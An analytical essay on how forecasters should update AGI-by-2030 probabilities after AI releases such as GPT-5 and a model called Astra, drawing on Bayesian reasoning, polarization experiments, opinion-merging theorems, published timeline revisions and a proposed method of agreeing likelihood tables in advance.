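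This is roughly what Richard Sutton would expect. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is known for the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He told *Nature*, in an article carried by *Scientific American*, that the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to hand-crafted symbols, so the shorthand that Astra developed itself doesn't contradict his view.

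Whether the notes favour Marcus or Sutton depends on how probable they were under each view. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, though Astra's were unusually precise and dense. If nearly every language model writes such notes, they are weak evidence for either view. A more informative test would be to stop Astra from writing symbolic notes or code and measure how far its score fell. A large fall would show that the symbols helped, but not whether engineers needed to build them in.

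### A result can favour symbols and short timelines together

Suppose a reader with views somewhat like Marcus's thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and an 80% chance that AGI will need symbolic methods, and treats the two questions as independent. These figures are also invented. Each cell gives the likelihood of a result like Astra's under one combination of answers, followed by the reader's probability for that combination before and after seeing the result.

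| | Symbolic methods needed | Symbolic methods not needed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 0.40; 16% → 45% | 0.15; 4% → 4% |
| AGI later or never | 0.10; 64% → 45% | 0.05; 16% → 6% |

The reader's probability of AGI by 2030, the sum of the top row, has risen from 20% to 49%. Their probability that AGI needs symbolic methods, the sum of the first column, has risen from 80% to 90%. This reader could write an article claiming to have been right and the companies that relied on scaling wrong, and few people would guess from it that the author now thinks AGI by 2030 is more than twice as likely as before.

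A second reader, closer to Sutton, also starts at 20% for AGI by 2030 but is only 20% sure that symbolic methods are needed. This reader thinks general learning better explains the result, and so swaps the likelihoods in the two columns. The second reader also ends at 49% for AGI by 2030, but drops from 20% to 10% on the need for symbolic methods. The two readers have updated in opposite directions about methods but made the same update about dates, so if they argue in public about what Astra proved, their disagreement will be real but won't be about when AGI will arrive.

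A dispute about methods can become a dispute about dates if a reader thinks the two are connected. For example, someone might believe that AGI needs symbolic methods and that these will take decades to develop. Suppose this person gives a 60% chance that symbolic methods are needed, split into 10% for AGI by 2030 and 50% for later AGI, and a 40% chance that they aren't, split into 20% for AGI by 2030 and 20% for later AGI. A result that is three times as probable if symbolic methods are needed, whatever the date, would raise the person's probability that they are needed from 60% to 82% and lower their probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 23%.

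Astra's success is hard to read as evidence that AGI is far off. People who thought AGI needed symbols expected it to come late because nobody knew how to combine symbols with neural networks, and a leading company's model had just used something like that combination to solve unfamiliar games. Marcus's own doubts have been about language models more than about AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he argued in December 2025 that LLMs would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could. To the extent that he credits Astra's success to symbols, he has less reason to cite their absence as evidence for a late date.

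## Telling reasonable divergence from biased reading

Marcus had also felt vindicated in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The public thought GPT-5 was a flop, while even Marcus found Astra impressive, so a critic might suspect that he would claim support from any release. Sceptics suspect the same of enthusiasts, who can call a strong model progress and a weak one a brief delay. Two careful people can update in opposite directions from the same release, but neither can reasonably expect to update in the same direction whatever the release shows.

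### What the other outcome would have done

*Conservation of expected evidence* is the rule that a prior must equal the average of the posteriors a person expects, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a hypothesis H is true, then either the result E occurs as well or it doesn't. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives:

**P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)**

Observers A and B from the first example began with a 30% probability of AGI by 2030. A gave the costly benchmark win a total probability of 16% and rose to 56% when it happened. The win therefore accounts for 9 of A's original 30 points (0.16 × 56%). The other 21 must come from the 84% of cases without a costly win, so A's forecast has to fall to 21/84, or 25%, if there is no such win. B gave the win 8.5% and fell to 18% when it happened. By the same calculation, B must rise to about 31% without a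 costly win.

The two changes don't have to be the same size. A had a small chance of rising by 26 points and a large chance of falling by 5, so the expected change was zero. A could even predict that the forecast would probably fall. Suppose five releases in a row each offer the same chance of a costly win, and their results are independent once we know whether AGI is coming by 2030. A has a 46% chance of seeing no win in any of them, and would then lower the forecast five times, from 30% to 11%. A would have followed the rule each time, even if the repeated cuts looked like stubborn pessimism to an onlooker.

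B is harder to check, because nobody would notice a rise of one point. It helps to divide the outcomes more finely. B had said that a cheap win would favour short timelines, so suppose B held these invented likelihoods:

| | Probability if AGI comes by 2030 | If later or never | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap win | 0.30 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Costly win | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18% |
| No win | 0.65 | 0.85 | 25% |

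B expects to end up below 30% most of the time, but has named a result that would more than double the forecast. Another sceptic might dismiss the cheap win too, arguing that the company must have trained on the puzzles, and drop to 25%. This sceptic would finish below 30% in every case, which the rule excludes, and should either lower the forecast today or admit that some result would raise it. An enthusiast makes the same mistake in the other direction by moving to 56% after a costly win but staying at 30% without one, reasoning that companies probably have better models in private.

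Passing this test shows only that a person's opinions fit together. B could pass it with likelihoods that nobody else finds believable.

### Surprise at a release one expected

The rule also limits how much people can expect to change their minds in the long run. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance can't think there is more than a one-in-three chance of someday reaching 30%. A higher chance would put the average of the sceptic's possible future forecasts above 10%, even if all the others were zero. Likewise, someone at 90% can't think there is more than a one-in-five chance of someday falling to 50%.

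Readers can easily break this limit without noticing, because a working model is more vivid than a forecast of one. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, is 75% sure that next year's best model will master unfamiliar games, and would raise the AGI forecast to 60% if it did. That forecast should already be at least 45% (0.75 × 60%). A reader who waits for the release and then says it changed everything is mostly reacting to something they already expected. A sceptic can make the same mistake by predicting that a model will disappoint and then treating the disappointment as major new evidence.

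People who find this kind of inconsistency in their own forecasts should correct it, because keeping the 30% forecast to look consistent would prolong the mistake.

### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence that people move the same way whatever they read comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw only the result, then the method, the criticisms and the researchers' replies. At both stages the students rated how much their own attitude had changed, from −8 to 8. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reprint the averages in the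 appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020):

| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study for deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result of the study against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study for deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study against deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When the students had seen only the results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. After reading the details and criticisms, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it had just read. Supporters also rated the study for deterrence as much better conducted than the other, and opponents did the reverse. Taken at face value, the last two rows show people failing the test.

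Jern and colleagues offered a Bayesian explanation for the combined result, but two weaknesses in the experiment make it doubtful that there was much to explain. First, the students estimated their own change of attitude, and someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may think they have become surer when they haven't. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization when they asked people to report their own change. According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that instead compared attitudes measured before and after found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, report that people did sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

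The other weakness is that all the students read the same two studies, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking hard about the death penalty.

### What happened with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with better controls and 686 participants (the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*). Among the 118 people who read one study on each side, the self-reported changes followed much the same pattern as in 1979 but were larger. Others were randomly assigned to read two studies for deterrence, two against, or a pair that included inconclusive results. Those who read two studies for deterrence ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two against. This difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents.

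Guess and Coppock also tested evidence on gun control, soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and videos about the minimum wage. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant. The one effect in the opposite direction was not significant. These are group averages, and Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some individuals may have moved the other way. After one pair of opposing videos, people's answers were more spread out than after neutral ones. That could mean some people resisted the message, or just that the videos persuaded some people more than others.

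In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from many such experiments that groups with very different opinions usually respond to information in the same direction and by similar, small amounts. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax. Among people recruited online, support rose on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among policy professionals, it rose by 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the last estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no change. Coppock thinks that theories of backlash confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it.

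Coppock makes an exception for messages about which group supports what. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable towards it and Democrats less. Much commentary on AI releases mixes a test result with news of who is celebrating it, so people may react to either. None of these experiments was about AI, and unlike prominent forecasters, few participants had a public reputation to defend.

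### When people distrust the source

*Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups did move in opposite directions. The researchers told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that people are warming the climate. In Australia, acceptance of human-caused warming rose more among supporters of free markets than among opponents, which narrowed the gap between them. In the United States, the information raised perceptions of scientific agreement overall, but strong supporters of unregulated markets came to think that scientists agreed less and became less convinced that people were causing the warming. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers and traced the reversal to a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists.

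As with benchmarks, distrust alone can weaken an update but not reverse it. To become less convinced by a consensus, a person must also think that scientists are more likely to announce one if human-caused warming is false than if it is true. By the conservation rule, that person would have to become more convinced of human-caused warming on hearing that scientists disagreed. Anyone who would doubt it more whether scientists agreed or disagreed fails the test. The fitted network shows that active distrust could produce the answers people gave, but not that the distrust was justified.

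### Dorst on predictable polarization

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) accepts that Bayesian models like Jern and colleagues' can explain how two people diverge after seeing a particular result. But neither person in such a model can expect, on average, to move in a given direction, because the opposite result would have moved them back towards each other. Dorst points out that real people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In 1961, for example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain philosophical distinction and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion about it, but he could predict from his choice of university which opinion he would come to hold, even though the choice was no evidence either way.

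Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, gives a numerical version. Nathan is 50% sure that abortion is wrong and 50% sure that guns increase safety. He thinks the two questions are unrelated, so he also gives a 50% chance that the claims are either both true or both false. He is about to start following politics, and he knows that most people who do become either Republicans who believe both claims or Democrats who believe neither. Suppose he gives each of these futures a 40% chance, and in either one he would be at least 70% sure of his party's pair of answers. Then his expected future confidence that the claims are both true or both false is at least 56% (0.8 × 70%), which is higher than his present 50%, and a standard Bayesian cannot expect his confidence to rise in this way.

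Someone new to AI who is choosing between an enthusiasts' forum and sceptical newsletters might already know that a year of the first would shorten their timeline and a year of the second would lengthen it.

Dorst thinks that predictable drift can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to respond to it. In his example, a person sees a word with missing letters and has a few seconds to decide whether any real word fits. A coin toss has determined whether one does. Someone who finds a word can be certain, but someone who finds none may have missed it and so, according to Dorst, should stay near 50%. On average, the person becomes more accurate but also more confident that a word exists. After many puzzles, this person can predictably become confident that most have solutions, when only about half do.

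*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker. Dorst says in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?* that finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, while finding none can leave a person unsure what to think. After an AI release, a sceptic may look for flaws in benchmark wins while an enthusiast looks for flaws in reports of failure. Both can find real flaws, and their views can move further apart as a result.

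The main objection is that failing to find a word is evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the person finds a word 60% of the time when there is one. If the search fails, their confidence that there is a word should drop from 50% to 29%. They have a 30% chance of ending at certainty and a 70% chance of ending at 29%, which averages 50%, so the predictable drift disappears. The essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends this standard Bayesian objection. Dorst answers that people can't always tell what their evidence supports, so they can reasonably be unsure how far their confidence should drop.

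The objection is strong for word puzzles, because people can learn how often they miss a word. Dorst's account is more plausible for benchmarks, because hardly anyone knows how often they overlook flaws in them. But even Dorst describes the result as a long-run drift away from the truth. Sceptics and enthusiasts who know which way they are drifting could reduce the drift by looking as hard for flaws in results they like as in results they dislike.

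### Marcus on GPT-5 and on Astra

Two days after the launch, Marcus (2025) wrote in *GPT-5* that the model still broke the rules of chess and misunderstood images, much as he had anticipated two weeks earlier. He concluded that pure scaling, or building ever larger models of the same kind, "simply isn't the path to AGI". He felt most vindicated by a new Arizona State University study, which found that models' step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike their training data. He asked the field to give a chance to neurosymbolic AI with explicit models of the world. Thirteen months later, he was pleased that Astra seemed to build such models.

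These are claims about different propositions, and both can be true. Scaling alone might fail while symbolic models of the world succeed. Whether the theory passes the test depends on what it would count as a failure:

| | Fails at unfamiliar tasks | Succeeds at unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model without explicit world models | Supports Marcus | Counts against him |
| Model with explicit world models | Counts against him | Supports Marcus |

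Marcus can put GPT-5 in the top left and Astra in the bottom right without contradicting himself, as long as he can tell which row a model belongs in before he sees how well it does. He has a fairly good case with Astra, since in 2025 he had named explicit world models as the missing ingredient.

GPT-5 is a harder case for Marcus. In July 2025, he presented o3 and Grok 4 as successes for neurosymbolic AI, partly because they could run code. In August, he called GPT-5 barely better than Grok 4 and treated it as a failure of pure scaling. If running code is enough to put Grok 4 in the bottom row, a similar model with similar tools belongs there too, and its failures count against symbolic methods. Marcus could reply that running code doesn't amount to having a model of the world, but then o3 and Grok 4 supported his theory less than he had claimed.

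GPT-5's flaws also can't have added much to his confidence if he expected them. Suppose he was 80% sure that scaling would fail and 90% sure that GPT-5 would have the usual flaws. Seeing them could raise his confidence to 89% at most, and only if their absence would have made him give up the theory completely. He did say he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding many ridiculous errors, but he said this after they had found them.

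In the same essay, Marcus dismissed "AGI in 2027" as marketing. He did not say how likely he had thought it was before GPT-5, or how much the release changed his mind.

### The same test for optimists

Altman is a company executive, not a forecaster, but he had made the optimistic case before GPT-5 came out. Marcus quotes him as writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. At the GPT-5 launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o perhaps to a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. About 3,000 people then signed a petition to get an older model back. If Altman had expected users to feel they were talking to an expert, their reaction should have made him at least slightly less confident in his judgement of models. When Astra came out, it was Brockman who suggested that AGI might have arrived.

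In these remarks, neither man gave a date for AGI or named a result that would have made him more doubtful. Both sell the models they were describing, so their public enthusiasm is a poor guide to their private forecasts.

A more careful optimistic reading is that GPT-5 was on the existing trend and so changed nothing, while Astra was ahead of the trend and brought AGI closer. This is consistent only if a model behind the trend would have pushed AGI further away. Suppose a forecaster at 30% gives a release a 25% chance of being behind the trend, a 50% chance of being on it and a 25% chance of being ahead of it. If a release on the trend leaves the forecast at 30% and one ahead of it raises the forecast to 40%, one behind it must lower the forecast to 20%. A forecaster who would dismiss a weak release because one model proves nothing should also stay at 30% after a strong one.

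Marcus says many people sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI. Those people couldn't point to the trend to justify keeping their timelines unchanged, and should have lengthened them. The Metaculus forecast did move later during 2025, so its forecasters were not treating everything as good news, although not all of them were optimists.

Public statements alone don't show whether Marcus or Altman was biased. We would need to know how likely each man thought the result was before the release, since that limits how much it should have changed his mind. We would also need to know what he would have forecast after the opposite result, since he might have claimed victory either way. Marcus could now say that a better GPT-5 would have shaken his confidence, and Altman could say that a worse one would have shaken his, but nobody could check either claim.

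## Whether further releases bring the two sides together

Neither Marcus nor Altman has published the numbers that would show whether he read GPT-5 fairly. But with more releases, enough shared evidence might bring the two sides together, whatever they thought of any one model. A theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives this some support. As Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz explain in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), two people who see the same results and update by Bayes' rule will eventually make the same predictions about future results, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

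Ruling something out means giving it a probability of exactly zero. The condition applies both to single results and to patterns over an endless series of releases, such as the share that produce a high score. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that opinions generally won't merge unless the condition holds. Priors that meet it can differ by any amount.

Take the two observers from the earlier benchmark example. Both began at 30% for AGI by 2030, but one was 90% sure that the benchmark measures general ability and the other only 20% sure. They agreed on how probable a high score was for each combination of a good or bad benchmark and near or distant AGI, and gave every combination some chance, so they meet the condition. If every release in an independent series scores high, their forecasts for AGI by 2030 change like this:

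| High scores in a row | Observer who trusts the benchmark | Observer who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 26% |
| 3 | 92% | 29% |
| 5 | 97% | 45% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 86% |

A long run of high scores is most probable if the benchmark is good and AGI is near, so enough high scores eventually outweigh the second observer's distrust. But the gap grows to 63 points before it shrinks, and someone who stopped watching after three releases would think the two observers were moving apart permanently.

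### When one record fits two explanations

Suppose one number in that example changes, so that a high score has a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4 if the benchmark is bad and AGI is far off. That is the same probability as if the benchmark is good and AGI is near. If 60% of releases then score high, the record fits both explanations equally well, and no number of further releases can show which is right. The trusting observer ends up at 79% for AGI by 2030 and the distrustful one at 10%. They disagree about what the scores mean, but both give the next release a 60% chance of scoring high. The theorem still holds because it guarantees agreement only about future scores.

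Economists call this an identification problem. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can matter even when people are only slightly unsure what a result means.

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, are judging whether AGI is coming by 2030. Ruth expects high scores in 70% of releases if it is and 30% if it isn't, give or take half a percentage point. Omar expects 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the scores have nothing to do with AGI, in which case all frequencies are equally likely.

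After an enormous number of releases, the frequency turns out to be 70%. Ruth expected that frequency if AGI is near, so she becomes almost certain that it is. It matches neither of the frequencies Omar expected, so he concludes that the scores have nothing to do with AGI and returns to his prior. If the frequency were 72%, Omar would become almost certain that AGI is near and Ruth would return to her prior. If Ruth's prior was one third and Omar's was two thirds, they finish at least 33 percentage points apart whatever the frequency is. Before the releases, each was 99% sure of learning the truth and nearly as sure that the other would not.

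Making the 1% smaller doesn't guarantee agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which people are certain what the signals mean, some way of adding a vanishingly small doubt leaves their beliefs far apart. Other ways can preserve agreement; in their main example, it survives if the doubts follow a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and fails if the tails are heavy.

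They also show that two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time before separating, because a short record can't reveal fine differences. It would take roughly 2,000 releases to tell a frequency of 70% from one of 72% with any confidence. AI companies won't produce that many comparable models by 2030, and by then the argument about that date will be over. Such small doubts therefore can't explain why people disagree about AI now. Large differences over what a result means, like the one between observers A and B, can have an effect without thousands of releases.

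Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with an example that applies more directly. Traces of nuclear material at one site in a country suggest a secret weapons programme, and traces at three sites look like proof. But if inspectors found traces everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. A forecaster could likewise take the first few mastered benchmarks as signs that AGI is near, but begin to doubt the benchmarks if models master dozens more while ordinary work hardly changes.

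### Three costly wins

Observers A and B both began with a 30% probability that AGI would arrive by 2030. A thought a costly benchmark win was three times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and B thought it was half as probable. Suppose three such wins occur, the wins are independent given the date of AGI, and neither observer revises the likelihoods. A multiplies the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 3 for each win and reaches 81 to 7, or 92%. B halves the same odds for each win and reaches 3 to 56, or 5%.

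If A and B kept those likelihoods forever, they would eventually agree only if costly wins made up between about 7% and 19% of releases, in which case both would become certain that AGI is not coming by 2030. Above that range, A would become certain that it is coming and B that it isn't. Below it, B would become certain that it is coming and A that it isn't. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem doesn't apply here, because A thinks the long-run share of costly wins might be 30% and B gives that no chance.

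Real releases aren't independent. A few companies make most of the leading models, often by similar methods, and a success on one benchmark encourages rivals to aim for it too. If one new technique made all three wins possible, the second and third may have been nearly inevitable after the first, regardless of when AGI arrives. They would then add almost no evidence, and A and B should stay near 56% and 18%. Someone who counts every release as independent evidence will become far too confident in either direction.

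Releases are also evidence about whether the assumed likelihoods are right. B had put the chance of three costly wins in a row at about 1 in 1,400, while A had put it at about 1 in 110. After seeing something that improbable, B should wonder whether the original likelihoods were wrong. Suppose B had been only 90% sure of them and had given A's likelihoods the other 10%. B's forecast would fall to 24% after the first win, then rise to 33% after the second and 55% after the third.

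But if B had instead put the 10% on the view that costly wins have a probability of 0.30 no matter when AGI arrives, the same three wins would leave the forecast at 25%. In both cases B learns that costly wins are more common than expected, but whether B moves closer to A depends on which explanation B had considered beforehand.

### Who has moved, and which way

Because some forecasters publish dated figures, we can check whether the two sides have moved apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for two of the group's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact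 would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives a second-hand figure for the median Metaculus forecast for "general AI" as of February 2026. If both sources refer to the same question, this median continues the series that Wiblin reported for 2025.

| Forecaster | Period | Before | After | Stated reason |
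|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 to April 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lifland | December 2025 to April 2026 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| Panel's experts | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | 7.86 | 8.06 | None given |
| Panel's superforecasters | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | 7.50 | 7.89 | None given |
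| Panel's members of the public | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | 7.18 | 7.25 | None given |
| Metaculus | During 2025 | July 2031 | November 2033 | None given |
| Metaculus | End of 2025 to February 2026 | November 2033 | July 2033 | None given |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier, and the gap between them shrank slightly, to about two years. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Both now think this length doubles about every four months, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5 months.

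Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what the measurements mean. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. That change by itself brings the date about six months closer at his new rate of doubling. Another forecaster could have accepted the same METR measurement, found Opus 4.6 disappointing in daily use and raised the requirement.

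In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Partly because people disagree strongly about how time horizons will grow, it had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates. However, the forecasters chose the inputs for each and concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

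The August forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of the authors had explicitly assumed this before, so the small change since April may partly reflect a different question. The update appeared 18 days before Astra, and the AI Futures Project had not published another by 2 October.

### Group averages and individual people

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures include 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The difference between the average expert and the average superforecaster fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but the difference between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

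Individuals varied more than the averages suggest. Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% moved against the trend, falling by more than a point. Participants may not have grown further apart, since someone whose answer fell may have started near the top of the scale and ended in the middle. The institute's summary doesn't separate those who began with high expectations from those who began with low ones.

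One figure suggests that experts have moved closer together. The share who thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% by spring 2026. This doesn't show whether experts at the two extremes also moved toward the middle. The figure also measures views on AI's importance, not on when AGI will arrive, which could be late even if AI has a large impact by 2040.

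The institute asked about AGI in the spring, but it published no earlier answer for comparison. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

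The panel's forecasts of METR's measurements show that people can agree on the next result and disagree about later ones. The panel forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups had probably underestimated progress, so this result doesn't help much in deciding which group is right.

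Forecasters have predicted some benchmark results quite well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. A forecaster could predict all such scores accurately and still have no good idea when AGI will arrive.

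*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) follows named people, because a group's median can shift when its membership changes, even if no one changes their mind. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the collection who updated moved their dates earlier.

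Nearly all of these forecasters moved their dates in the same direction in each period, first one way and then the other. If releases were driving the camps apart, we would expect some to move earlier and others later. The evidence has clear limits, though, because the author accepted fairly different definitions of AGI and rounded the forecasts to four dates. The author also included only people who had published at least two dated forecasts, which excludes critics who never give a date.

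A single event can still lead panelists to opposite conclusions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists predicted when American, British or EU authorities would first restrict an AI model's release on safety grounds. Those who expected this soon saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, so the decision would make official restrictions less necessary. Observers with different background assumptions could update in opposite directions in the same way, although the panelists were forecasting regulation and the summary doesn't report how much Anthropic's decision changed anyone's forecast.

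### The missing before-and-after study

None of these sources compares the same people's AGI timelines immediately before and after one release, so none measures how common opposite updating is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help separate real updates from noise, because the same people are questioned repeatedly. The panel already runs every month, but to study a release, the institute would need to ask the same AGI question in the waves before and after it, and report the changes separately for people who initially predicted early dates and those who predicted late ones.

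Noise is a serious problem for such a study. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely and decided they were near Lifland's on both milestones. No new model had come out in between. If a survey had recorded the first answer before a release and the second after it, researchers would have attributed the change to the release. They could measure how much forecasts move anyway by surveying a comparison group twice with no major release in between.

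Other records come close to the right design. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) sets out one researcher's views from before Anthropic announced Mythos. He left them unrevised and linked to his later updates separately, so readers can compare his views before and after the announcement, but only for him. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical test results. Their answers show how they expected to interpret such results, which may differ from what they would conclude after seeing a real one.

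Public reactions can't reliably show whether the two sides are converging. Journalists who want a comment on a new model tend to call people already known for a position, and someone whose forecast has gone from 30% to 33% has little reason to write about it. Interviews and posts therefore overrepresent people with fixed positions, and probably make forecasters as a whole look more divided and less likely to change their minds than they are.

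## Agreeing on likelihoods before a release

Few of the people who argued about o3 and Astra had said beforehand how they would interpret the results. An *advance agreement* is a record of the likelihoods each party gives to the possible outcomes, written before anyone knows the result. The parties only need to agree on what the possible outcomes are and who decides which one occurred. They can still disagree about AGI, and even about the likelihoods.

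### Drawing up the table

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes in enough detail for a stranger to tell which one occurred. The list should cover cost, harness and training on similar tasks as well as the score, because people argued about all of these after earlier releases.
2. Each party writes down the probability of every outcome if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and again if it arrives later or never. Each set must add up to 100%.
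3. Compare the parties' likelihood ratios, and look for outcomes where one party's ratio is above 1 and the other's is below it.
4. Ask both parties what they are assuming about those outcomes, and write down any other observation that could test the assumption.
5. Name a judge whom both parties accept, and say what the judge should do if the evidence is unclear.

Suppose a new benchmark of unfamiliar tasks is about to come out. An optimist and a sceptic, who both give AGI by 2030 a 30% probability, want to record what the best result in the benchmark's first year would mean. They define a win as a score of at least 80% on hidden tasks. A win is clean if the model used the organisers' own harness and its maker confirms that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark's tasks or imitations of them. A win is cheap if each task costs no more than paying a person to do it. If several rows of the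 table apply, the judge uses the highest one. All the probabilities are invented.

| Best result in the first year | Optimist's likelihoods (short, long) | Optimist moves to | Sceptic's likelihoods (short, long) | Sceptic moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, clean win | 0.30, 0.10 | 56% | 0.30, 0.05 | 72% |
| Costly, clean win | 0.30, 0.15 | 46% | 0.10, 0.20 | 18% |
| Win that isn't clean | 0.20, 0.20 | 30% | 0.15, 0.25 | 20% |
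| No win | 0.20, 0.55 | 13% | 0.45, 0.50 | 28% |

The two would update in opposite directions only after a costly, clean win. A cheap win would move both in the same direction, and the sceptic further. The optimist has also accepted that a year without a win should cut the forecast by more than half, so they will find it hard to argue afterwards that one benchmark proves nothing.

They can now focus on the second row, where they disagree most about the world in which AGI is near. The optimist gives a costly win a probability of 0.30 in that world, and the sceptic gives it 0.10. They differ because, like A and B, they disagree about how fast the price of a new ability will fall. They can test this by checking a year later how far the price of the winning score has fallen. The sceptic might agree in advance to raise the 0.10 to 0.25 if the price falls tenfold. If both think such a fall is equally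 probable in either world, a costly win followed by a tenfold fall in price would leave the sceptic at 35% instead of 18%.

### Scoring people who never agree

A record is useful even if the parties can't settle any of their differences. Observers A and B never agreed about the costly win in the first example, but A had given it a total probability of 16% and B 8.5%. Bayes' rule applies to forecasters as well as dates, so when the win happened, it favoured A's forecasting model over B's by 16 to 8.5, or about 1.9 to 1.

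An onlooker who had trusted A and B equally should now give 65% weight to A's model and 35% to B's. Averaging their new forecasts with those weights gives a 43% chance of AGI by 2030, up from 30%. The onlooker can make this update without deciding who was right about expensive benchmark wins.

A single score of 1.9 to 1 is weak evidence, but scores multiply. If A did equally well on five results in a row, the combined score would be about 24 to 1. Because releases aren't independent, both observers must state a new probability for each result after seeing the earlier ones.

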